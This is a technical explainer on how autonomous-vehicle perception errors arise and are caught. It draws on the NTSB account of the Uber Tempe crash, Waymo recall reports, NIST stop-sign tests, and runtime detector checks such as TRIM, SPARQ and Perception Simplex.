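In a hypothetical example, a detector classifies 9,900 of 10,000 objects correctly. Its confidence score is below 0.9 for 60 of the 100 errors and for 990 of the correct answers. An alarm for every score below 0.9 would therefore miss 40 errors and raise 990 false alarms. If the car passes 1,000 objects an hour, that is about 100 false alarms an hour, far too many to slow down for each one. False alarms outnumber the errors caught because errors are rare, and rare failures cause the same problem for a sensor alarm.

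### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The details below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

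The sensors had registered Herzberg in good time. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, and the software tracked her until the crash. The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier.

The cameras probably helped less. Herzberg becomes visible in the forward recordings only about 2 seconds before impact, although investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see considerably better than in the recording.

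| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other, from lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
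| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber's software predicted Herzberg's path wrongly because of how it handled a change of class. It normally predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for its class. Whenever the class changed, it ignored the previous positions, so the object had no known speed and the software usually predicted that it would stay where it was. When the class persisted, the software predicted that Herzberg would continue along the left lane, the typical goal of a vehicle or bicycle there. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, it never predicted that she would be in the car's lane.

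At a normal walking pace, she would have moved about 6 metres sideways between the first detection and the last row of the table. If the software had kept her earlier positions, it could probably have predicted that she was crossing, even while misclassifying her. Uber later changed the software to keep these positions.

The software classed unknown objects as "other", assigned them no goal and treated them as stationary. It considered them possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path, so the classification did not make the car more cautious. A detector that can report an unknown object therefore helps only if the planner responds with more caution.

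Classifying her correctly might not have been enough either. The NTSB found that the design did not consider pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software assigned no typical goal to such pedestrians, though it could have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian.

### The delay before braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of Herzberg. By 1.2 seconds, it could no longer do so, and avoiding her by braking would have exceeded Uber's limits of 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s² per second for its rate of increase.

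Uber's software then suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled almost 19 metres. The delay was meant to give the system time to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

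When the second ended, the car still could not avoid a collision within the limits. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard in that situation to reduce the force of the impact, so it sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

A rough calculation shows that the car could have stopped normally if its prediction had been correct by 2.6 seconds before impact. It was then still about 49 metres away, and stopping from 72 km/h within Uber's limits takes about 42 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 22 metres away. The police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond and then worked at that rate, the impact speed would have been roughly 24 km/h.

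### Other causes in Tempe

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, rather than misclassification, as the probable cause. It attributed that failure to her phone, which had distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show and looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. She looked away again 6 seconds before impact and looked back about 1 second before it. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

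The investigators also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to prevent them from becoming complacent. They traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

The software could alert the operator to other problems. About 19 minutes earlier on the same trip, it warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. Uber had designed it to hand control to the operator suddenly after a sensor error or system fault, but neither occurred as the car approached Herzberg.

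Uber had also disabled the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

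Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real result might have been worse. In the simulations, automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. This suggests that the decision not to brake immediately did as much harm as the changing labels. Recording Tempe simply as a misclassification crash would overlook the braking design, the disabled backup and the operator.

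### Sorting Waymo's recalls

Later cases are harder to sort because the public documents contain much less detail. Manufacturers describe a defect to NHTSA in a Part 573 report. The table covers six of these reports, which Waymo filed between 2024 and 2026. In all six, the field for the cause is empty or marked as not reported, so the last column is based on Waymo's description of the defect and events.

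| What the car encountered | Had the software detected it? | Error that the report supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed backwards at an angle | Yes | Wrong prediction of its movement |
| Utility pole in an alley | Yes | Low "damage score", combined with a gap in the map |
| Chains and gates | Unclear | Detection or response |
| School bus with its lights flashing | Yes | Wrong decision to drive on |
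| Flooded road | Yes | Slowed down but did not stop |
| Ramp closures, Phoenix | Signs not recognised | Missed or misread signs |
| Closed motorway lanes, San Francisco Bay Area | Unclear | Wrong priority, failure to recognise the closure, or both |

None of the reports states that the software gave an object the wrong class. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) comes closest. It describes an empty Waymo car that hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024. Waymo wrote that such a collision required four conditions: the pole was within the road with no hard edge mapped around it, the perception system gave it a low damage score, it was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

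The damage score is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would cause, though Waymo does not define it. The software could have correctly identified the object as a pole and still given it too low a score, so the report does not establish that this was a misclassification. Waymo corrected both the software and the map on all 672 affected vehicles.

A post on a road-safety blog, *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), raises the question of how a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Its writer suspects that the car could have driven safely down the middle of the alley and that pulling over exposed the error. A car also pulls over to reach a minimal risk condition, so a fallback triggered by a sensor failure could steer it into an object that its software has misjudged.

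The flooded road is a much clearer case of a wrong action. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, then continued at reduced speed. Better recognition of water would not have corrected this. As an interim remedy, Waymo restricted where and when its cars drive when the risk of flooding on faster roads is higher, which amounts to a smaller operational design domain.

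In the school bus case, the cars stopped or began to stop for the bus but then drove on before it switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The software determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved on. Waymo told NHTSA that the full sensor suite "remained fully functional" as the cars passed, so a sensor-health monitor would have had no fault to respond to.

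In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle. Several minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt in either collision. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes the error as a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's movement. The second car ran the same software as the first, so it repeated the error instead of providing an independent check.

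Some collisions can't be attributed to either misclassification or another error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) refers to 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo attributes them to how the software detected the object or how it responded. Lidar beams could plausibly miss a thin chain, but a gate should produce many echoes, so the 16 collisions may not share a single cause.

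### The construction zones

Waymo's 2026 construction-zone recall covers several kinds of error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed motorway lanes. Waymo attributes the May events to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

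Those two explanations call for different fixes. If the software recognised the closure but ranked it below another hazard, more training images of cones would not help. Waymo changed both how the software recognises closures and how it ranks hazards. It also made the cars slow down when they detect they may be in a construction zone.

That last change resembles a degraded mode, except that the car enters it because of what it recognises on the road rather than the state of its sensors. This is sensible for doubtful cases, but it can't help when the software doesn't flag a possible construction zone.

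The problem recurred after the fix. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a California motorway, and the next day another tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the department as saying the incidents occurred despite the corrective actions after the May events.

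Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one concerning closed motorway lanes and the other concerning police officers directing traffic. The second followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer who was then temporarily hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). These press accounts do not show whether the cars failed to recognise the closures or the officer, or recognised them and responded wrongly.

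### Measuring errors on hidden and altered signs

Crash reports and recalls reveal only errors that led to an incident, but controlled tests can reveal others. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST tested five camera-based detectors on stop signs, including partly hidden and vandalised ones. The detectors were two versions of YOLO, two of DETR and one of RT-DETR, all well-known general-purpose networks. Most of the scenes came from CARLA, a driving simulator.

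For each image, the researchers recorded the score that each detector gave to the class "stop sign", replaced any score below 0.20 with zero, and calculated the mean and standard deviation across the detectors. If four detectors give 0.9 and the fifth gives 0.15, a car that relied only on the fifth would miss the sign. The 0.15 becomes 0, so the mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.36, which shows strong disagreement.

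The detectors pass if the mean score reaches a threshold while the car still has room to stop. The researchers calculate the stopping distance from the speed, the reaction time and the road's friction. At 30 mph (48 km/h) with a one-second reaction time, this distance is about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet asphalt.

The dry figure is optimistic. Vassilev and colleagues describe it as a comfortable stop, but it requires braking at about 7 m/s², roughly the threshold above which Uber's software treated braking as an emergency. At a gentler 4 m/s², the car would need about 36 metres to stop. A sign that the detectors recognise only at 30 metres would pass the test, but the car would still have to brake hard.

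Fog and low sun had the greatest effect, and they also degrade the camera's input. Hiding part of an object increased the disagreement between the detectors, and combining this with bad weather reduced their performance. The effect grew with distance, which is a concern because the car has to classify objects early.

These results are evidence that current detectors can misread a familiar object when part of it is hidden, but they do not provide an error rate for robotaxis. The detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs and used no lidar, radar or map. The researchers used recordings from a real car only as a qualitative check. The method also doesn't distinguish a missed sign from a misclassified one, because both give a low score for "stop sign".

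An assessor needs to know how often an error lasts long enough, and occurs close enough to the car's path, to make the car's plan unsafe. The NIST study does not measure this. Benchmark scores from real recordings do not either, because mean average precision (mAP) does not show which errors affect driving.

### How far better sensors and training help

Manufacturers can reply that such errors are already rare and becoming rarer. Different sensors compensate for each other's weaknesses, and engineers can use each reported mistake as new training examples and send a correction to a fleet within weeks, while human drivers have to learn from their own mistakes.

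The best support for this is Waymo's safety record. The company claims that its cars have 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. It also claims a twelvefold reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it put more cars on the road.

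These figures make it plausible that serious perception errors are rare in Waymo's cars, but they don't measure those errors directly. A robotaxi never drinks or looks at a phone, so it could have far fewer crashes than a person and still misread unusual objects more often. Crash figures also leave out near misses. For instance, Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus error but did report 12 traffic citations.

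A low error rate per object can still add up across a large fleet. If 4,000 cars each pass 10,000 objects a day and the software dangerously misreads one in 10 million, the fleet will average four dangerous errors a day.

Redundant sensors help more when an error comes from weak data than when the software draws the wrong conclusion from good data. A radar can detect a truck whose white side blends into the sky in a camera image. In Tempe, however, the radar and the lidar both detected Herzberg, and the software that combined their data still kept changing her classification. A backup has to work differently from the main system because, as Bansal and colleagues point out, duplicate computers can't correct a flaw in an algorithm they all run.

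There is also some evidence for better training. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). But Uber ran this test itself on a crash it had already studied, so the result shows only that it could correct a known error. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash.

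Vassilev and colleagues think the only known way to reduce the danger from unfamiliar objects is to train on every possible road condition, and they doubt that anyone can do this. Real recordings are expensive to collect and label, and synthetic ones can make detectors worse on real roads.

Software updates can also introduce errors. The school bus problem appeared only after Waymo changed its prediction software, although the feature that made the cars move out of the way already existed. Waymo finished installing a fix in November 2025. The Straits Times reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry a year later into whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said it was in place.

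## Checking the learned detector while it runs

If the learned detector makes an error while every sensor works, the car keeps driving normally unless something checks the detector itself. A detector check looks for signs of an error in the detector's output, or in the calculations behind it, whether or not a sensor has failed. Its alarm can slow the car, stop it or switch it to the fallback detector.

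Researchers often grade these checks by AUROC, the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen bad frame a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect check scores 1.

### Confidence and disagreement

The check that needs the least computation raises an alarm when the detector's confidence is low. It can fail to flag a misclassified object, because the detector may still give an unfamiliar object a score of 98%. It works even less well for missed detections, because the detector often outputs no box for a missed object, which leaves no score to test.

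In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) ran a lidar detector on 6,019 frames from nuScenes. They counted a frame as bad if the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. When they used a low top detection score in a frame as the warning sign, the AUROC was 0.436, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so at least one usually gets a high score.

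An ensemble is a set of copies of the same network, each trained from different random starting values. Every copy runs on each image, and the system raises an alarm when their answers differ widely. Suppose five copies detect a person with a wheelbarrow and label it a bicycle, with scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.98, 0.96 and 0.99. The scores barely differ, so the system raises no alarm. All five copies learned from the same recordings, so they are likely to make the same mistake about an object that does not appear in those recordings.

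Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, observed this in a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. (This Bansal is not the lead author of *Perception Simplex*.) Five copies of the network agreed on a wrong answer from some starting positions, and disagreed from others where the aircraft would have stayed on the runway. The result also depended heavily on the alarm threshold.

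The NIST tests on stop signs compared five detectors of several designs, which makes a shared mistake less likely than with five copies of one design. However, all five were trained on the same photographs.

### Inputs unlike the training data

A novelty test measures how far the current input is from the training examples. One common version stores the detector's internal features for many training images. At run time, it finds the stored features nearest to those of the current input and raises an alarm if they are far away.

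Unfamiliar inputs and detector errors overlap less than one might expect. On the nuScenes frames, a test based on the 50 nearest error-free examples reached an AUROC of 0.617. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tried three novelty tests on ordinary photographs of people. Their detector found 64.3% of the people across all the images, and between 65.1% and 65.5% in the images that remained after a novelty test rejected suspicious ones at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The tests barely helped, probably because most of the people the detector missed were small or partly hidden in ordinary images.

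Zimmermann and colleagues therefore trained a check to predict missed people directly. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from images without labels. Two small networks convert each set of features into 64 numbers, which define a direction in 64-dimensional space. If the two directions are less than about 32.5° apart, the check accepts the image. Two random directions in such a space are almost always close to 90° apart, so an image that either network represents poorly should normally trigger an alarm.

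With this check, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted images, up from 64.3% without it. This large gain comes from setting difficult images aside. For the share to rise that much, at least 24% of all the people must have been in rejected images. But a car still has to drive through the rejected frames, more slowly or with another detector.

The new check's advantage also shrank on unfamiliar kinds of image. Across six of them, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the detector found an average of 34.2% of the people in images that the new check accepted, compared with 32.8% in images that the best novelty test accepted. In the weather images, which matter most for driving, the figures were 71.4% and 68.3%.

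The Connected Dependability Cage by Aslam and colleagues uses a novelty test, the Anomaly Monitor, to decide when to switch from the learned detectors to the geometric fallback. One method they name is the autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Its reconstructions are poor for images unlike its training data, so the size of the error serves as the alarm score. The monitor is also meant to catch familiar objects that behave in unfamiliar ways, such as a cyclist riding on the back wheel.

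In the car park test, the monitor flagged the person lying in the road, and the team then retrained the perception network with the recording. On the second run, the network recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the monitor raised no alarm. This shows that recording and retraining works, but the second run repeated a scene the network had just learned. Retraining could also remove an alarm without correcting the underlying error, if the monitor starts treating a scene as familiar while the detector still misreads it.

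*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that identifies situations in which perception is untrustworthy, using fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. An assessor can read these rules and object to them, which is impossible with an autoencoder. The rules still misclassify some situations.

No novelty test can detect an error on a familiar input. If the training data contain thousands of people standing at kerbs and the detector misses a person at a kerb, the image still looks normal.

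### Consistency over time

Real objects do not vanish, so software can compare each frame with earlier ones. If the detector has reported a pedestrian 25 metres ahead for ten frames and the detection disappears while nothing blocks the view, the check raises an alarm. Engineers can write similar rules for a label that alternates between two classes, or for a traffic light that changes from green to red without showing yellow.

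Rules like these need a list of detected objects. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes writing rules for systems that use learned features instead. One such rule, from robotics, is that a gripper holding an object must not drop it before reaching the deposit box.

The TRIM check looks for patterns over time in the detector's internal features. For each feature channel, it calculates the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. A small network takes these figures from four frames, covering 1.5 seconds, and estimates the probability that the detector has missed something in the latest frame. The network runs in 0.16 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

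Using four frames instead of one raised the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. At a setting that catches 95% of bad frames, the share of good frames with a false alarm fell from 81.8% to 75.9%. The detector made errors in 918 of the 6,019 test frames, which gives roughly these numbers of alarms:

| Bad frames caught | Good frames flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 459 | 1,219 |
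| 80% | 50.2% | 734 | 2,561 |
| 95% | 75.9% | 872 | 3,872 |

At the last setting, the check would flag 79% of all frames, so a car that slowed down for every alarm would nearly always drive slowly. Even at the first setting, almost three-quarters of the alarms are false. An alarm doesn't show where the missed object is, or whether the detector missed it completely or only placed it more than 3 metres off. Yatbaz and colleagues present the check as an additional signal that takes little computation, not as a safety mechanism by itself. It might be more useful for choosing which recordings engineers should examine.

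Checks that follow detected objects over time cannot catch an object the detector never reports, because there is no earlier box to compare, or an object given the same wrong class in every frame, because the output is consistent. *When Every Millisecond Counts* (2025) describes missed detections in a system that looks for dangerous behaviour in traffic by following detected objects. In blurred frames with small objects, the detector found nothing, so the danger monitor failed too. When the detector finally reported an object very close to the car, the monitor had no history for it and gave it a score of only 0.56.

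### Agreement between sensors

A camera-based detector and a lidar-based detector can check each other. In the Connected Dependability Cage, the Function Monitor compares the class, distance and size of the objects that separate learned detectors report. It raises an alarm if the reports differ by more than limits taken from a hazard analysis. It checks only a zone around the car that grows with speed and bends with the steering angle, because a disagreement about a distant parked car rarely matters.

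Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor with a picture of a car fixed to a box in the road. The camera detector reported a truck, while the lidar detector received a few points and did not classify them. When the box entered the zone, the monitor reported the conflict and the vehicle made an emergency stop.

The test used only two detectors, although the design requires a majority to confirm each object. When the two disagree, neither has a majority, so the software can stop the car but cannot determine which detector to exclude.

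Disagreements could be frequent. Suppose each detector independently misses 5% of the objects in the zone. Then exactly one detector reports the object for 9.5% of objects, and neither does for 0.25%. If the car passes 100 objects an hour in the zone, the check could raise nine or ten alarms an hour, while both detectors would miss one object every four hours. The monitor compares only reported objects, so it cannot raise an alarm for an object that both detectors miss.

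Agreement on position also says little about class. The lidar can confirm that a traffic light is there, but not that it is green.

### Errors that affect the planned path

Most of the errors these checks look for are harmless, such as missing a parked car far from the planned path. But missing a pedestrian on that path can be fatal, so a system-level monitor takes the car's plan into account.

Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) built such a monitor, called SPARQ, in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*. It takes in the scene as the car's software describes it, the plan, and a report from a separate perception monitor, such as the estimated position and speed of a missed vehicle. A network then classifies the plan as safe, risky or safety-critical. If the plan is dangerous, SPARQ searches a set of alternatives for a better one.

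To train SPARQ, the researchers deleted a vehicle or another road user from scenes recorded in Las Vegas. A planner produced paths for each altered scene, and a slower program graded them with the missing road user restored. SPARQ learned to predict those grades. It can assess about 256 plans in 24 milliseconds and select an alternative in another 6. A car at 50 km/h moves about 40 centimetres in those 30 milliseconds.

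SPARQ classified 90% of the plans correctly. The table compares its results for the most dangerous class with those of a more cautious method, which rejects any plan that crosses the region the missed road user could reach by steering, braking or accelerating.

| Method | Safety-critical plans caught | Safety-critical warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ | 92% | 72% |
| Whole reachable region | 99% | 30% |

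The cautious method misses fewer dangerous plans, but seven in ten of its warnings are false. It may also reject every alternative, so that the car can only stop. In one example, it rejected a lane change that SPARQ had correctly classified as safe.

SPARQ's main weakness is that it does not find missed road users itself. In the tests, it received the state of the deleted road user as an input. If a real perception monitor accurately reported half of all missed road users, SPARQ would catch at most about 46% of all dangerous plans caused by missed road users. The tests also did not cover misclassified road users.

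In their aircraft study, Chakraborty and colleagues avoided the need for a separate report by training a classifier to recognise images that lead to trouble. They first calculated the set of starting positions and headings from which the aircraft would leave the runway within ten seconds. They then labelled each simulated camera image by whether its starting state was in that set, and trained the classifier on 240,000 images.

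Labels based on the final outcome differ from labels based on the size of the error, because the steering sometimes recovered from a bad position estimate and a small error sometimes grew until the aircraft left the runway. On some runways, the network confused a side marking with the centreline in daylight but performed better at night because the marking was hard to see.

The researchers chose a threshold that would catch 99.5% of a separate set of images known to lead to failure. On new images, the average catch rate rose from 98.0% with the standard threshold to 99.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 94.3% to 89.8%. The method's statistical guarantee applies only if new images resemble those used to set the threshold. At Newark, an airport absent from training, the classifier caught between 98.1% and 98.8% of failures, below the target. It also handled yellow runway lines poorly because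 no training runway had them.

The researchers tried two fallback controllers. One replaced the camera's position estimate with a noisy GPS-like signal. The other reduced the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s for each flagged image until the images looked safe again or the aircraft stopped. Slowing down reduced the share of starting states that led off the runway by 42%, from 25.75% to 14.83%. This is encouraging, but at the system's 25 images a second, the aircraft would slow at only 0.25 m/s². A car with a pedestrian ahead needs to brake about 20 times as hard.

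*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a method for correcting the perception output while the system runs, rather than only raising an alarm. It aims to keep the whole system out of unsafe states, such as a car drifting from its lane. Experts have to name the main environmental factors in advance, so the method offers little protection from any factor they leave out.

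The monitor also has to act while the car still has enough distance to stop, allowing for delays in sensing, computing and braking. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that a planner may be unable to find a safe path in time even after a monitor has detected the failure.

### Perception Simplex as a permanent check

Perception Simplex runs a geometric detector all the time, rather than keeping it in reserve until the learned one fails. Bansal and colleagues divide the software into a mission layer, which drives the car with learned detectors, and a safety layer, which uses the geometric detector to look for obstacles that the mission layer has missed. Their mission layer is Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.

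Whenever either layer updates its list of objects, the safety layer goes through these steps:

1. Take the next obstacle from the geometric detector's list.
2. If the learned detector's objects cover it closely enough in distance and width, return to step 1.
3. Otherwise, calculate whether the obstacle could be in the car's path before the car can stop. If so, brake at once.
4. If it poses no such risk, return to step 1.
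5. When no obstacles remain, leave the mission layer in control.

Suppose the geometric detector finds obstacles at 12, 18 and 30 metres. The learned detector has a box around the one at 12 metres, so the software goes on to the next. The learned detector has no box around the other two. The obstacle at 18 metres is a wall beside the road and poses no risk, but the one at 30 metres is in the lane, so the car brakes.

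The brakes release as soon as the learned detector finds the obstacle it had missed. If a deer jumps into the road, the car brakes until the learned detector reports it. The mission layer then decides what to do, even if that means hitting the deer. Early braking still gains time and reduces speed. But if the learned detector reports the deer only in every other frame, the steps as written would apply and release the brakes repeatedly, so an engineer would need to add a delay before release.

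The geometric detector and the comparison together took about 8 milliseconds on average and 48 at worst, compared with 69 and 129 for Apollo's object-finding step.

False alarms matter more here than in a fallback detector, which may run for only a few minutes. When exhaust steam produces a false obstacle, the learned detector usually reports nothing there, and the software cannot distinguish this from a missed obstacle. If this causes needless braking seven times an hour, as in the earlier example, and the learned detector misses a real obstacle on a collision course once in 1,000 hours, there would be about 7,000 needless interventions for each useful one.

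### The 2,400 simulation runs

Bansal and colleagues tested the design with a vehicle in the car's path. They combined eight starting speeds, from 5 to 40 m/s, with ten distances, from 10 to 100 metres, and ran each combination ten times in each of three configurations, for a total of 800 runs per configuration.

| Configuration | What controls the car | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Mission only | Apollo, with the safety layer off | Show normal driving |
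| Mission crash | Full braking from the start | Show the best possible braking |
| Fault injected | Both layers, with the obstacle deleted from Apollo's output | Test the check |

A run ended in a collision, a safe stop or a safe pass around the obstacle. Below the limit of 17.71 m/s, the fault-injected runs matched the collision results of braking fully from the start, even when a combination counted as a collision if any of its repetitions crashed. Above the limit, they had more collisions, because the geometric detector might not find the vehicle until the car was too close. The car with the injected fault could not complete its trip in either speed range, because the safety layer can only brake.

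The agreement below the limit is a weaker test than it looks. Those runs used only 5, 10 and 15 m/s, giving 30 combinations of speed and distance. With braking at 7.5 m/s², a collision was unavoidable in only one, at 15 m/s from 10 metres away. The other 29 left at least a third of a second to spare. An extra delay of 0.3 seconds would therefore probably not have changed the outcomes, even though the formula assumed a total delay of 0.01 seconds. Runs at 17 m/s, with distances in steps of 1 metre, would have tested the limit much better.

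Above the limit, even instant full braking could prevent a collision in only 21 of the 50 combinations. Some of the safe stops were partly due to luck, because false alarms sometimes made the car brake early and the geometric detector sometimes detected the vehicle beyond its guaranteed range. At 35 and 40 m/s, a few cars became unstable and left the road. The researchers excluded those runs, which were about 0.3% of the total.

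### Errors that a check for obstacles does not catch

Perception Simplex tests whether an obstacle exists. It offers no protection when both layers agree on whether one is present but the correct action depends on what the object is.

| Situation | Geometric detector | Learned detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck across the lane | Obstacle | Nothing | The car brakes |
| Red light | No obstacle in the lane | Green light | No braking |
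| Deep water on the road | Level surface or no echoes | Clear road | No braking |
| Pedestrian about to step off the kerb | Obstacle beside the lane | Post in the same place | No braking |

The pedestrian mislabelled as a post in the last row is the least obvious case. The safety layer could calculate that someone at the kerb might reach the lane before the car stops, but the software skips this calculation because the learned detector has reported an object there and the obstacle counts as found. The wrong label then passes to the prediction software, which predicts that the object will stay still.

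For the same reason, this check would probably not have made the car brake in Tempe, where Uber's software tracked the pedestrian until the crash. Bansal and colleagues nevertheless list that crash among those that motivated their work. Engineers could apply the collision test to every obstacle, whether or not the learned detector has found it. The car would then brake for the person labelled as a post, but also for many people who were only waiting at the kerb.

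Traffic lights and water need other checks. A map can show that a junction has a signal, and a second camera can read its colour independently. For water, engineers could treat a patch of road that returns no lidar echoes as unknown instead of clear, though this would cause false alarms on wet asphalt.

### When both detectors miss the same obstacle

Adding a second detector seems to promise enormous gains. Suppose the learned detector misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 and the geometric detector misses 1 in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle with probability

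0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001,

or 1 time in 10 million.

Now suppose a tenth of the learned detector's misses have a cause that also makes the geometric detector miss. A black car that returns almost no lidar light could do this if both detectors rely on lidar. For the other nine-tenths, the geometric detector keeps its usual miss rate. The probability becomes

0.0001 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001,

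or about 1 in 100,000. That is a hundred times worse, although neither detector's own miss rate has changed.

The table gives the rate of joint misses for different shares of common causes. The last column shows the rates if the geometric detector were ten times better.

| Share of the learned detector's misses with a common cause | Geometric detector misses 1 in 1,000 | Geometric detector misses 1 in 10,000 |
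|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 910,000 | 1 in 990,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

When a tenth of the misses have a cause common to both detectors, improving the geometric detector tenfold barely reduces joint misses. Reducing the share with a common cause from 10% to 1% makes joint misses about nine times rarer. In a fleet that passes 40 million objects a day, independent detectors would both miss four of them. A common cause behind a tenth of the misses would raise that to about 400. Most of those objects would not be in a car's path, but the ratio would be similar for those that were.

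Perception Simplex removes some shared causes of error because its geometric detector has no training data, so gaps in the learned detector's training recordings cannot affect it. It does not remove causes that begin in the sensor. If the learned detector also uses the lidar, a frozen scan or a dark surface can mislead both detectors. A camera-based detector shares fewer causes of error with a lidar-based geometric detector, but thick fog would still affect both.

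The same reasoning applies to the other checks. TRIM uses the features of the detector it monitors, so neither TRIM nor the detector can detect an object that leaves no trace in those features. The check by Zimmermann and colleagues adds a network with different training, but that network examines the same photograph, so neither network can detect a person hidden by glare.

Engineers can estimate the common share by collecting obstacles that the learned detector missed and running the second detector on the same recordings. If the common share is 10%, the second detector will also miss about 20 of 200 such obstacles. Finding them is difficult because an obstacle that every detector on the car missed does not appear in the car's logs unless the car hits it or someone labels the recording by hand.

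## Testing the arrangement and estimating the remaining risk

An assessor needs separate tests for sensor failures and for detector errors that occur while the sensors are working, because testing sensor failures provides almost no evidence about those detector errors.

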